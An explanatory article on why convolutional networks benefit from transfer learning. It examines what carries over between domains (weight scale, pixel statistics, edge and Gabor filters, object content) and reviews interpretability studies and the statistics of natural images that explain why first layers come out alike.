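# Transfer of Learned Image Features Between Domains: What Convolutional Networks Reuse

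## Convolutional networks and what it means to reuse a feature

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images using small grids of numbers, called filters, which it learns from labelled examples. Learning good filters takes many photographs, so engineers usually start with a network already trained on a large collection and continue training it on the images they want to classify. This practice, called transfer learning, works even when the two collections have little in common. For example, a network trained on animals usually learns to sort landscapes faster than one that starts from random numbers.

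It is not obvious why, since most pictures of a coastline have no animal in them. Perhaps the network has learned something about what photographs depict, such as how water or foliage looks, and applies it to the new pictures. Or it may have learned only regularities that hold for nearly any photograph, for instance that neighbouring pixels tend to be about equally bright. Either would make learning faster, so we cannot tell from the faster learning alone which explanation is right.

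### From pixels to a class

The network receives a grayscale image as a grid of numbers, typically from 0 for black to 255 for white. A filter is a much smaller grid, often 3×3, of numbers called weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds up the products.

A filter whose three rows are all (−1, 0, 1) gives 570 on a patch whose three rows are all (10, 10, 200), dark on the left and bright on the right. Each row contributes (−1 × 10) + (0 × 10) + (1 × 200) = 190. On a uniform patch where every pixel is 120, each row contributes −120 + 0 + 120 = 0, so the total is 0. A patch that is dark above and bright below also gives 0, because its left and right columns match. The filter therefore detects vertical edges. Brightening the whole first patch by 50 leaves its total at 570, since the weights add up to zero, and mirroring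 it left to right changes the total to −570.

These nine weights are not specific to animals. A white horse in front of a dark barn and a sunlit cliff against a storm cloud both produce the value 570.

The network slides the filter across the image and writes the result for each position into a new grid, the feature map. Each entry in that map is the output of one unit. Because the weights are the same at every position, the filter can detect the same pattern anywhere in the image, and it needs few weights. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, contrasts the 9 weights of a 3×3 filter with the 256 that a single unit would need if it had its own weight for every pixel of a 16×16 image. A colour image has three grids, or channels, for red, green and blue, and a 3×3 filter spans all three, so it has 27 weights. After the sum, the network adds a learned offset and replaces any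 negative result with zero, so the −570 of the mirrored edge becomes 0. Without this replacement, two successive layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

A layer has many filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to the feature maps of the layer below, so each unit depends on a larger region of the image. A second-layer unit combines a 3×3 patch of first-layer outputs, each of which depends on 3×3 pixels. Because those regions overlap, the second-layer unit depends on 5×5 pixels. A third-layer unit depends on 7×7. Most networks also include pooling steps, which keep only the largest value in each 2×2 block of a feature map and so halve its height and width. With two 3×3 layers, a pooling step, two more layers, another pooling step and a fifth layer, each unit at the top depends on 24×24 pixels. That region is large enough for the unit to respond to corners, textures and perhaps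 an eye or a roofline. The pattern that makes a unit respond is its feature. It depends on every layer below as well as on the unit's own filter, so the same filter will respond to a different pattern if the lower layers are different.

The final layer turns the top feature maps into one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

Training adjusts the network's weights, which start as random numbers. The network classifies a small batch of labelled photographs, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong its scores are. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates, layer by layer from the last to the first, how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. Each weight is moved slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch. Training may take many thousands of these steps.

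The size of the random initial weights matters a good deal. In a layer whose units each take n inputs, weights with standard deviation s multiply the variance of the signal by roughly n × s². Birchfield passed random data through 20 layers with 16 inputs per unit and s fixed at 0.05. Each layer kept about 4% of the variance, and the final output was around 10⁻²⁷, effectively zero. The standard remedy for networks that zero their negative values is to set s to the square root of 2/n. So a pretrained network might learn a new task quickly simply because its weights are a suitable size.

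### Copying layers from animals to landscapes

Pretraining is a network's first round of training, done on a source dataset. The network then moves to a target dataset. The usual source is the part of ImageNet used in an annual recognition contest. It has 1,281,167 labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals.

Suppose the source is a collection of animal photographs, the target is a collection of landscapes with classes such as coast, forest and mountain, and the network has eight layers. The animal network's last layer is of no use for the target, because its outputs stand for animals such as lynx and otter. The standard procedure is to copy the first n layers into a new network, give the remaining layers random weights, and train on the target. With n = 3, layers 1 to 3 come from the animal network and layers 4 to 8 start with random weights. *How transferable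 are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes this procedure and then measures its effects layer by layer.

The engineer can then freeze the copied layers, so that their weights stay fixed while the upper layers train on landscapes, or fine-tune them, so that all eight layers change. Yosinski and colleagues explain that the choice depends on the number of target images relative to the number of copied weights. With few landscapes and many weights, fine-tuning risks overfitting, in which the network memorizes its training photographs and does badly on new ones. With plenty of landscapes, that risk is smaller, and fine-tuning lets the copied filters adapt.

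In a small demonstration, Birchfield trained a network to tell airplanes from automobiles, with 300 training images of each, and reused its layers to tell cats from trucks, with only 15 of each. A network with random initialization averaged 63.6% accuracy on the test images over eight runs, where guessing would give 50%. Freezing the copied layers and training a new classifier on top of them gave 69.5%. Fine-tuning the copied layers, in steps about 30 times smaller than those for the new classifier, gave 76.7%. Birchfield credits generic low-level features such as edges and colour blobs. That may well be right, but the experiment cannot show it, because trucks and automobiles also share wheels and windscreens, and there was no run with frozen random filters to show how much a new classifier could do without learned features.

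### Three ways to measure the benefit

Torrey and Shavlik (2009), in *Transfer Learning*, list three ways in which transfer can improve a learning curve: a higher start, a steeper rise and a higher final level. The higher start is mostly absent here, because a network with a random output layer for its new classes begins at about chance accuracy regardless of what its earlier layers have learned. The steeper rise is the speed-up, the factor by which transfer cuts the training steps needed to reach a given accuracy, and the higher final level is the accuracy gain.

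The saving in target data is a separate quantity, defined as how many fewer target examples the pretrained network needs for the same result. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured it for language models in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) by working out how much data a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss starting from random weights.

These measures can come apart. The figures below are invented, as an illustration, for two networks learning from the same 50,000 landscape photographs.

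| Training steps | Pretrained on animals | Random initialization |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 78% | 52% |
| 20,000 | 80% | 70% |
| 40,000 | 80% | 78% |
| 80,000 | 80% | 80% |

The pretrained network reaches 78% eight times sooner, but the accuracy gain is zero. Stopping both runs at 5,000 steps would show a gain of 26 points, which would disappear with further training. Now suppose that only 500 landscape photographs are available, and that the pretrained network levels off at 60% and the randomly initialized one at 45%. The accuracy gain is then 15 points, and longer training would not remove it. If the randomly initialized network would need 2,000 landscape photographs to reach 60%, pretraining saves 1,500 photographs and reduces the target data needed by a factor of four.

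Real training curves have behaved in much this way. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained networks to locate objects in about 118,000 photographs from a dataset called COCO. After 180,000 steps, the pretrained network had an average precision of 40.3 out of 100, and the randomly initialized network had 36.8. In runs of 540,000 steps, the two were about level, with 41.1 for the pretrained network and 41.3 for the other. With 10,000 photographs they still ended level, though the pretrained network needed 60,000 steps and the other 220,000. With 1,000 photographs, the pretrained network scored 9.9 and the randomly initialized one 3.5, which rose only to 5.4 when the training settings were tuned in its favour. The randomly initialized network fitted its 1,000 training photographs just as well but did worse on new ones, so faster training would not have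 closed the gap.

Pretraining can also greatly speed up training without improving accuracy on tasks other than locating objects. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that fine-tuning came close to its best result about 17 times faster on average than training from random weights (1,151 steps versus 19,531). On their datasets of car and aircraft models, the final accuracies were about the same. *A Scaling Law for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer* (2021) notes from earlier studies that pretraining can even lower the final accuracy when there is enough target data. These speed-ups also leave out the computation used for pretraining. He and colleagues found that training from random initialization caught up after roughly as much computation as pretraining and fine-tuning take together.

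Pretraining can greatly reduce the amount of target data needed, even when the target images look nothing like the source images. In *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026) trained networks to generate radiology images and scored the output by its statistical distance from real scans, with lower scores being better. A network pretrained on ImageNet and given a quarter of the scans scored 42.5, while a randomly initialized network given all of the scans scored 55.5. These networks were transformers, not convolutional networks, so the figures apply to the landscape case only by analogy.

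### Four things that might carry over

What passes from the animal network to the landscape network could be any of the following, or several at once:

1. the scale of the weights, meaning how large they are in each layer;
2. statistics of pixels and patches, such as the spread of brightness and the correlation between neighbouring pixels;
3. edges, textures and shapes;
4. object and scene content, meaning features that track what a picture depicts even when its appearance changes.

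Only the last would amount to a grasp of what pictures show. Each would leave different traces if it alone explained the benefit.

If pretraining helped only by setting the scale of the weights, one could measure the mean and variance of the weights in each layer of the animal network, draw random weights with the same mean and variance, and keep the whole benefit. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, tried this on medical images, and training sped up considerably although every learned feature was gone. The final score improved too. With 10,000 retinal photographs, on a measure of how well the network ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones, ordinary random weights scored 93.3%, scale-matched random weights 94.4% and full pretraining 94.8%. Georgiou and colleagues saw the opposite in their image generators, where scale-matched weights did worse than ordinary random ones,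 with a distance of 62.6 compared with 41.3, while true pretraining gave 32.3. Scale can evidently account for part of the benefit in some networks and none of it in others.

If the speed-up from pretraining comes from the statistics of pixels and patches, the labels should not matter. Suppose someone assigns the labels "lynx" and "otter" to the animal photographs at random. The animal no longer helps to predict the label, but the pixels are unchanged, so a speed-up due to these statistics or to the scale of the weights should survive. Shrinking the weights back to their original size after pretraining separates these two explanations, because it removes the effect of overall scale. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) did both in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, and in many of their set-ups the networks still trained faster than randomly initialized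 ones. Something besides scale must therefore carry over, and it does not need meaningful labels.

However, that something could be more complex than a brightness distribution. A network can form edge filters while it memorizes arbitrary labels, so a benefit that survives random labels is evidence against object content as the explanation, but not against edges. Testing for edges and shapes requires altering the images themselves. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) cut the target images into blocks and shuffled them, which keeps every pixel value but breaks up any shape larger than a block. If edges, textures and shapes explained the benefit, it should shrink as the blocks get smaller. It should also depend on how the weights are arranged within each filter, but very little on subject matter. For a landscape target, pretraining on animal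 images should work about as well as pretraining on other landscapes, provided that both contain similar contours and textures.

If networks instead reuse object and scene content, a network trained on animals should help much more with a second set of animals than with landscapes. The benefit should come from the upper layers, whose units depend on enough of the image to cover an object, and it should disappear when the source labels are random. It should also be greatest when there are few target photographs, because a network that already represents forests needs fewer examples of them. And networks that gain more from pretraining should hold more information about what the images show. Georgiou and colleagues tested this last prediction by training simple classifiers on the internal outputs of their generators to recognize 19 kinds of pathology. The classifiers scored about the same,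 56%, with the pretrained generator as with the randomly initialized one, although the pretrained generator produced far better images. This is evidence against content as the explanation for medical scans, but it is weaker evidence about landscapes, because ImageNet has no tumours but does have a good deal of sky, grass and water behind its animals.

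## What the lower layers respond to when inspected

Looking at what makes an animal network's units respond can help narrow down what it passes on to a landscape network. For the first layer, plotting the weights is enough. Each filter there spans the red, green and blue channels, so it can be shown as a small colour picture. Among patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one that looks like this picture gives the highest output. Plotting helps little in higher layers, where the weights apply to feature maps and have no colours.

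For higher layers, researchers can run many photographs through the network and collect the patches that activate a unit most strongly. But each patch also contains details that the unit doesn't respond to. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, addressed this by running the network backwards. They kept a single output of the unit, set everything else in its layer to zero, and worked down to the pixels. At each pooling step they put the value back where the largest input had been, and at each layer they set negative values to zero and applied the same filters, flipped. This produced a picture of the parts of the patch that caused the output. For one unit in the fifth layer, the nine patches that activated it most seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed the grass behind the objects.

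Researchers can also synthesise an image that excites the unit. They start from random noise, use backpropagation to calculate how changing each pixel would affect the unit's output, and adjust the pixels step by step to increase that output. The result does not depend on a particular collection of photographs. However, Zeiler and Fergus point out that the method needs a carefully chosen starting image and does not show how much the pattern can vary before the unit stops responding.

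All of these methods still require a person to look at the pictures and name what they see. The 2018 survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* describes this as a major limitation because the people doing the naming are usually the ones who devised the method.

### Edges and colour blobs

First-layer filters trained on natural photographs mostly turn out to be striped patches, which respond to edges at a particular angle, and blobs of colour, as *Convergent Learning* (2015) describes. The striped ones closely resemble Gabor functions, which neuroscientists use to describe cells in the first visual area of the brain. A Gabor function is a wave that fades out away from its centre:

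G(x, y) = c · cos(2πf·x′ + φ) · exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²)

Here x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ are the pixel coordinates rotated by the angle θ. The cosine produces the stripes, and the exponential makes them fade. Changing θ rotates the stripes, and raising the frequency f packs them closer together. The phase φ slides them sideways, σ sets how far the pattern extends before it fades, and c sets its overall strength. Some versions use two widths instead of one σ. The Gabor filters in *Learning Through Time in the Thalamocortical Loops* (2014), a model of the brain's visual system, have a width of 1.8 pixels along the stripes and 1.2 across them.

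The vertical-edge filter of the previous section is a Gabor function sampled on a 3×3 grid. With θ = 0, f = ¼ cycle per pixel, φ = −90° and a very large σ, the formula gives (−1, 0, 1) in every row. Setting φ to 0 turns each row into (0, 1, 0), which matches a thin bright line, and setting it to +90° gives (1, 0, −1), which matches an edge with light and dark reversed.

Learned filters fit the Gabor formula well but not perfectly. In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021), the 48 best-fitting first-layer filters of a trained network had a mean correlation of 92.61% with their Gabor approximations. This mean excludes the filters that fitted worse.

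A network's design also affects which patterns appear. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the first-layer filters of an earlier ImageNet network and found very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between. They shrank the filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and moved them 2 pixels at a time instead of 4, which gave more distinct filters and better classification. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) describes a network with no pooling layers in which Gabor filters, which respond to edges, appeared only in the third layer.

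### From edges to curves and fur

Zeiler and Fergus found that second-layer units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer units responded to textures such as mesh, and to printed text. Some fourth-layer units responded to dog faces or birds' legs.

The most detailed catalogue of lower layers came seven years later, in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). It sorts all 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1, a Google network trained on ImageNet, into families with similar responses. The sorting is based on synthesised images, photographs that excite each unit, and the weights connecting each unit to its neighbours. The 85% figure given below for the first layer comes from *Distill*, an item about the catalogue in the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

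| Layer of InceptionV1 | Typical families |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gabor filters and colour-contrast units, together 85% |
| 2 | Edges regardless of which side is darker, coarse patterns, colour contrasts, hatching |
| 3 | Lines (about 25%), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| 4 | Curves, small circles and eyes, triangles, absence of colour |
| 5 | Object boundaries, spirals, parting fur, very small heads |

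Olah and colleagues could often trace how one layer builds on the one below. The vertical-edge filter (−1, 0, 1) gives 570 for the dark-to-bright patch of the previous section and 0 for its mirror image, while its negative, (1, 0, −1), does the reverse. A second-layer unit that adds the two gives 570 for both patches, so it detects a vertical edge whichever side is darker. Gabor filters in InceptionV1 nearly always come in such opposite pairs. Third-layer units join short edges into lines and bends, and fourth-layer units join those into longer curves and circles. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, describes curves as slightly more complex than Gabor filters.

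*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes one of the less expected families, a group of fifteen fourth-layer units that respond where fine detail on one side meets smooth, coarse structure on the other, as when a sharp object is in front of a blurred background. Together they cover all orientations. Fifth-layer units combine them with edges and colour changes to detect object boundaries.

Nearly everything up to the fourth layer would be as useful for cliffs and treelines as for animals. The fifth layer is more mixed. It has fur units that respond where hairs part, and Olah and colleagues suspect that these result from the many dogs in ImageNet. In landscapes, the fur units might respond to windblown grass or be useless.

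The families are partly a matter of judgement. Olah and colleagues call them ad hoc and spent only a few minutes on some units. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) partly checks the families in the first two layers. It used independent component analysis, a statistical method that separates mixed signals, to look for how units' responses vary. All the expected variations appeared, including the angle, frequency and phase of edges, as well as contrasts such as orange against blue, but a person still had to recognize them in pictures.

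Some units are harder to catalogue because they respond to several unrelated patterns, so no single name fits them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same five layers. These are small additional networks that rewrite a layer's outputs as a combination of a few items from a learned set two to eight times the size of the layer. They recovered curve detectors that were missing from the catalogue of single units. A list of units can therefore leave out features that the layer represents.

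### A billion filters compared

If filters depend heavily on what the training images show, networks trained on different subjects should have visibly different filters. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) tested this in *CNN Filter DB* by collecting 1.46 billion 3×3 filters from 647 trained networks. They sorted the 71 training datasets into 16 visual categories, such as natural scenes, medical scans and astronomy.

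They first divided each filter by its largest absolute weight, so that only its shape counted. Principal component analysis then gave them nine basic patterns, and any 3×3 filter is the average filter plus some amount of each. For two groups of filters, they compared how these amounts were distributed and computed a distance:

D = Σᵢ aᵢ · [KL(Pᵢ, Qᵢ) + KL(Qᵢ, Pᵢ)]

Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the two groups' distributions for pattern i, and aᵢ is the share of variation in the filters that the pattern explains. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the distributions are identical, D is zero.

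The distances were small across most categories and tasks, except for medical networks. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that pretraining can work on almost any dataset that is large and varied enough. They attribute the medical exception to degenerate layers, in which many filters are close to zero or near copies of one another, as can happen when a network is too large for its task. But when they removed such layers from the collection, they found no clear relation between degeneracy and distance, so the exception remains unexplained.

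Among classification networks, the filters differed most in the first and last layers, which goes against the usual view that lower layers are universal. The collection is not enough to determine what this means for Gabor filters, because it leaves out the larger 7×7 and 11×11 filters that many networks begin with, and a 3×3 grid is too small to show much of a striped pattern.

The measurements also don't fully support the conclusion about pretraining. Shuffling an upper layer's 3×3 filters among its channels would leave D at exactly zero, since the set of filters is unchanged, but the layer would combine the wrong feature maps and its units would respond to something else. Two networks can therefore have a small D and quite different features. Dividing out the size of the weights also removes from the comparison a factor that might explain the benefit of pretraining.

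### Orientation in vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and let every layer combine information from all of them. Nothing in this design favours small local patterns, yet these models also learn to represent edges. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) tested trained transformers on 720 artificial striped images, made with the Gabor formula at 36 angles, 4 phases and 5 frequencies, and recorded the responses at nine depths, from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last.

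Their main measure tests whether images with similar angles produce similar responses. For each pair of images, they computed the difference in response and the difference in angle, then correlated these differences across all pairs. They also measured single units with an index that is 1 if a unit responds to only one angle and 0 if it responds to all angles equally. To count the selective units, they shuffled the angle labels many times and kept the units whose index was higher than expected by chance.

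In most of the models, the correlation rose and then fell with depth. It peaked at a depth of 0.25 in DINOv3, a model family trained without labels, and at about 0.1 in AIMv2, which learns by predicting image patches and text in sequence. The later layers still contain the information, since a linear formula could recover the angle with a score above 95% at every depth. The peak therefore marks where orientation most strongly organizes the responses. Early layers also settled early in training, much as Zeiler and Fergus had seen in a convolutional network.

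Mohan and colleagues then tested where fine-tuning should begin by freezing the layers below a chosen depth and adapting the rest. They used nine starting depths and nine tasks, including segmentation, depth estimation and edge detection. They report that, across six models, the best average result came from starting at or very near the orientation peak. For DINOv3, this means freezing about the first quarter of the network.

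This would fit the idea that early layers hold generic features worth keeping, but the evidence is weaker than six matches suggest. Three of the six models are DINOv3 in different sizes. Another is MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Its orientation score kept rising to the last layer, but adapting only the last few layers worked badly, so it is hard to see how the two peaks could coincide in that model. The training set also had only 983 photographs, all from eight buildings. With so few, adapting more layers raises the risk of overfitting, which could favour starting at a later layer whatever the early layers contain. Freezing the early layers also preserves everything in them, including colour and position, so the experiment cannot show that orientation is the useful part.

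### What a filter looks like and what it is for

A unit's role can differ from what it appears to detect. The triangle detectors in InceptionV1 respond to triangles, but Olah and colleagues found that later layers often use them to detect several edges at once. They also describe a fifth-layer unit that an automatic labelling method had matched to cats, but that seems to detect left-pointing whiskers. A whisker unit could also respond to thin branches or grass stems, so a strong response to a landscape would not mean that the network had detected anything catlike.

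Similar-looking units do not necessarily behave alike. *Convergent Learning* compared four networks trained separately on the same task. A second-layer unit for horizontal lines had an average output of 121.8 in one network, while similar units in two others averaged about 27. The first network may not rely on the unit more, because its next layer could compensate with smaller weights. Testing this would require removing or changing the unit and measuring the effect on the network's predictions.

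Some experiments have come closer to testing which features a classifier uses. *On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction* (Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues, 2017) measured how well each of the 12,416 features in a network trained on ImageNet separated the classes of 11 datasets, including birds, indoor scenes and knots in wood. Features from every level carried some information, by responding unusually strongly or weakly to a class, but a classifier may never use that information.

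*Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) restricted the filters in early layers to Gabor functions. Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary networks and was sometimes higher. Gabor filters are therefore sufficient for early layers, though an ordinary network might learn different filters that work equally well.

Even if two networks depend on the same edge filters, copying them might not save much time. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training photographs, while the upper layers took 40 to 50. A landscape network could presumably learn its own edge filters about as quickly. If only edge filters carried over, copying them would probably speed up training modestly when target photographs are plentiful, and help more when there are too few to learn good filters from.

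Hyperspectral images record well over a hundred wavelengths per pixel instead of three colours, so an ordinary first layer does not fit them. In *Transfer learning RGB models to hyperspectral images with trainable tensor decompositions*, Schönfeld, Devos and colleagues (2026) split each pretrained first-layer filter into a spatial shape and a colour, froze the shape, and trained new wavelength weights to replace the colour. On very small datasets of 190 to 1,146 samples, for tasks such as judging the ripeness of avocados, this was more accurate than the other ways they tried of adapting a pretrained network. The reused shapes may well have helped, but the method also has far fewer weights to fit to those few images than training a whole new first layer would, which may explain some of the advantage over that approach.

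## Why first layers come out alike: image statistics and training

Edge filters and colour blobs appear in the first layer so regularly that researchers who get anything else suspect a software bug or badly chosen settings, as Yosinski and colleagues remark. These filters may be the best ones for recognizing objects, or gradual training might produce them from any photographs, whatever the task. In the second case, a first layer copied from a network trained on animals to one for landscapes would contain nothing specific to animals.

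### What neighbouring pixels have in common

Photographs of coastlines, dogs and kitchens share some statistics. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, so they have similar brightness, and this correlation fades slowly with distance. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) found that pixels ten apart still had a correlation above 0.5.

One can also describe a photograph as a sum of waves of brightness, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that repeat every few pixels. The power of a wave is the square of its strength. In natural photographs, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the spatial frequency in cycles per pixel, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. The power spectrum is equivalent to the correlations between pixels, because a Fourier transform turns the first into the second. *Natural image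 statistics for mouse vision* uses this step. Both are second-order statistics, meaning they involve pixels only two at a time.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which image patches vary most. For a patch of two neighbouring pixels with equal variance and a correlation of 0.98, the principal components are the sum of the two brightnesses and their difference, each divided by √2. Their variances are in the ratio (1 + 0.98) to (1 − 0.98), or 99 to 1, so the standard deviation of the sum is about ten times that of the difference. In larger patches, the components look like waves, and the broad ones vary far more than the fine ones.

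Two such pixels mostly repeat each other. Chowers and Weiss credit Barlow with the idea of redundancy reduction, that early visual processing should remove this kind of repetition. Whitening does this for second-order statistics by rescaling the components so that they are uncorrelated and equally strong. Here, it boosts the difference between the pixels tenfold relative to their sum.

### Edge filters without labels

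Whitening alone does not determine which filters a layer should have, because many different sets of filters produce equally white outputs. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, added the requirement that only a few filters should be active at once. They described each patch I as a weighted sum of learned patterns φᵢ, with weights aᵢ, and adjusted both to minimize

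E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + β Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The squared term, summed over pixels, measures how far the weighted sum is from the real patch. The term with S penalizes codes that spread their activity over many patterns, and β sets the strength of that penalty. One of their choices for S, without a scaling constant, was S(a) = log(1 + a²). With this choice, a code with a single weight of 5 has a penalty of log 26, or 3.3, while a code with two weights of 3.54 has the same sum of squares but a penalty of 5.2.

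Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16×16 patches from ten whitened photographs of nature in the American Northwest, with no labels and no classification task. After about 400,000 patches, the great majority of the patterns were small and striped, each with its own position, angle and frequency, much like Gabor filters.

Principal components gave quite different patterns, mostly waves that filled the whole patch. Olshausen and Field also found that the components looked identical when they came from noise with the same power spectrum as photographs but with the positions of its waves scrambled. Second-order statistics therefore cannot distinguish a photograph from noise that contains no edges. As *Two-Dimensional Hermite Filters Simplify the Description of High-Order Statistics of Natural Images* explains, lines, corners and edges show up only in higher-order statistics.

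In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) looked for the same effect in trained networks. An edge filter gives almost zero on most patches, such as sky or a plain wall, and a very large value on a few, so its outputs do not follow a bell curve. The usual measure of this is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high when extreme values occur more often than in a bell curve. As three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the excess kurtosis of their first-layer outputs began near zero and rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. The researchers also saved the filters of one of these networks, AlexNet (the eight-layer winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest), and found that its Gabor filters formed during the same rise.

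The timing alone would not show that the network was picking up these statistics, but Ricci and colleagues obtained similar filters from ImageNet patches with independent component analysis. This method uses no labels and searches whitened data for directions along which the values depart most from a bell curve. With patches of d numbers, a standard version of the method needed on the order of d² examples to find one such direction. For a 7×7 colour patch, d² is about 22,000, and a single photograph contains thousands of overlapping patches. Even a fairly small landscape collection may therefore hold enough data to learn edge filters, if classifiers learn them about as efficiently.

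### Measuring how alike first layers are

Chowers and Weiss put a number on the resemblance between first layers. For a layer with K filters wₖ, and the principal components uᵢ of the training patches, they defined the energy profile as the list of values eᵢ given by

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

Each eᵢ is the layer's typical sensitivity to component i. With two-pixel patches, the filter (1, 1) responds only to the sum and the filter (−1, 1) only to the difference, so a layer containing both has e = 1 for each component. A 3×3 colour filter covers 27 numbers, so there are 27 components, and the similarity of two layers is the correlation between their 27 values of eᵢ.

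They trained two common network designs, VGG and ResNet. VGG is a plain stack of 3×3 convolutional layers, while ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32×32 colour images in 10 and 100 classes, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

| Correlation between energy profiles | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
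|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, different random initializations | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG, different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG and ResNet | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG, true and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG, after and before training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Before training, the random filters were about equally sensitive to all frequencies. Trained layers were most sensitive to intermediate ones, and nearly the same profile appeared in networks trained on random labels. This sensitivity could help with recognition, since lighting affects the lowest frequencies and noise the highest, but that doesn't explain why it appears when the labels are unrelated to the objects in the images. The random-label result fits the finding by Maennel and colleagues that pretraining on random labels can speed up later training.

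The energy profile does not depend on the overall size of the weights, so scale cannot explain the high correlations. But it also does not describe the shapes of individual filters, so a layer of waves that fill the patch can have the same profile as a layer of small edge filters.

### A formula for the profile

To explain the profile, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network. It has one convolutional layer, keeps negative values, and predicts by averaging each filter's output over the whole image and adding up the averages. Its loss is the squared error.

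In this network, each training step moves every filter by the same amount, and the movement along one principal component does not affect the others. Let mᵢ be how far the filters have moved along component i. Apart from constant factors, one step adds

η(bᵢ − λᵢ²mᵢ)

Here η is the step size, λᵢ² is the variance of component i in the training patches, and bᵢ measures how strongly the component covaries with the label. At first mᵢ is zero, so the filters move in proportion to bᵢ. As mᵢ grows, the other term slows the movement, which stops when mᵢ = bᵢ/λᵢ².

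Suppose that no single component helps to predict the label. Any finite dataset still contains small chance correlations, and these are larger for components that vary more, so bᵢ is roughly proportional to λᵢ. Adding up t steps then gives

eᵢ ∝ λᵢ · |1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ| / (η²λᵢ²)

The random initial weights also contribute a remainder, which disappears as those weights get smaller. Because η² is the same for every component, it does not affect the shape of the profile. The expression no longer contains the labels, so true and random labels give the same result.

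The formula gives the values below for η = 0.001 and two components with λ = 10 and λ = 1, which is about the ratio in the two-pixel patch. The values leave out η². A component's strength in the layer's output is its strength in the image times the layer's sensitivity to it, or λᵢeᵢ.

| Steps | e for λ = 10 | e for λ = 1 | Ratio of sensitivities | Ratio of strengths leaving the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
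| 1 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 10 : 1 | 100 : 1 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.095 | about 1 : 1 | 10.5 : 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.632 | 1 : 6.3 | 1.6 : 1 |
| No limit | 0.100 | 1.000 | 1 : 10 | 1 : 1 |

After one step, the layer is most sensitive to the component that already varies most. The strong component gets close to its final value within a few dozen steps, while the weak one takes thousands. If η is below 1 divided by the largest λᵢ², then (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ shrinks to zero as t grows, and the formula reduces to eᵢ ∝ 1/λᵢ. The strength leaving the layer is then λᵢ × 1/λᵢ = 1 for every component, so the layer whitens its input.

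Real training stops well before this limit, so it whitens only the stronger components. Chowers and Weiss found that a trained first layer reduced the correlation at a distance of ten pixels to around 0.2. Random filters left it almost exactly as high as in the original image, and perfect whitening would have reduced it to zero.

The formula also fits the profiles of ordinary networks, with a correlation of 0.90 on ImageNet, 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA, compared with about 0.1 for random weights. These correlations are slightly inflated because Chowers and Weiss chose t by searching for a good match.

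Two further experiments are more convincing because they changed the data and checked whether the profile changed too. In the first, Chowers and Weiss replaced CIFAR-10's object classes with ten new ones based on how much of a single component each image contained. The label now depended on that component, so the formula should no longer hold. When they used the fifteenth component, the correlation between the profile for these labels and the profile for random labels fell to about zero. In the second, they amplified one component in every patch and left the labels unchanged. The profile of a network trained on the true labels changed as the formula predicted.

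Some of the derivation's assumptions are doubtful. It requires different patches of an image to be uncorrelated, which conflicts with Chowers and Weiss's own measurement at ten pixels. The good fit suggests that this has little effect on the profile. Another assumption, that labels are nearly uncorrelated with single components, held when they checked it in CIFAR-10 and in ten ImageNet classes.

A more serious limitation is that training moves all filters in the simple network by the same amount, so any differences between them come from the random start. The formula therefore cannot explain why a real first layer has edge filters at many angles. This variety seems to require the higher-order statistics that Olshausen and Field's method picks up, and probably also the zeroing of negative values, which the simple network lacks.

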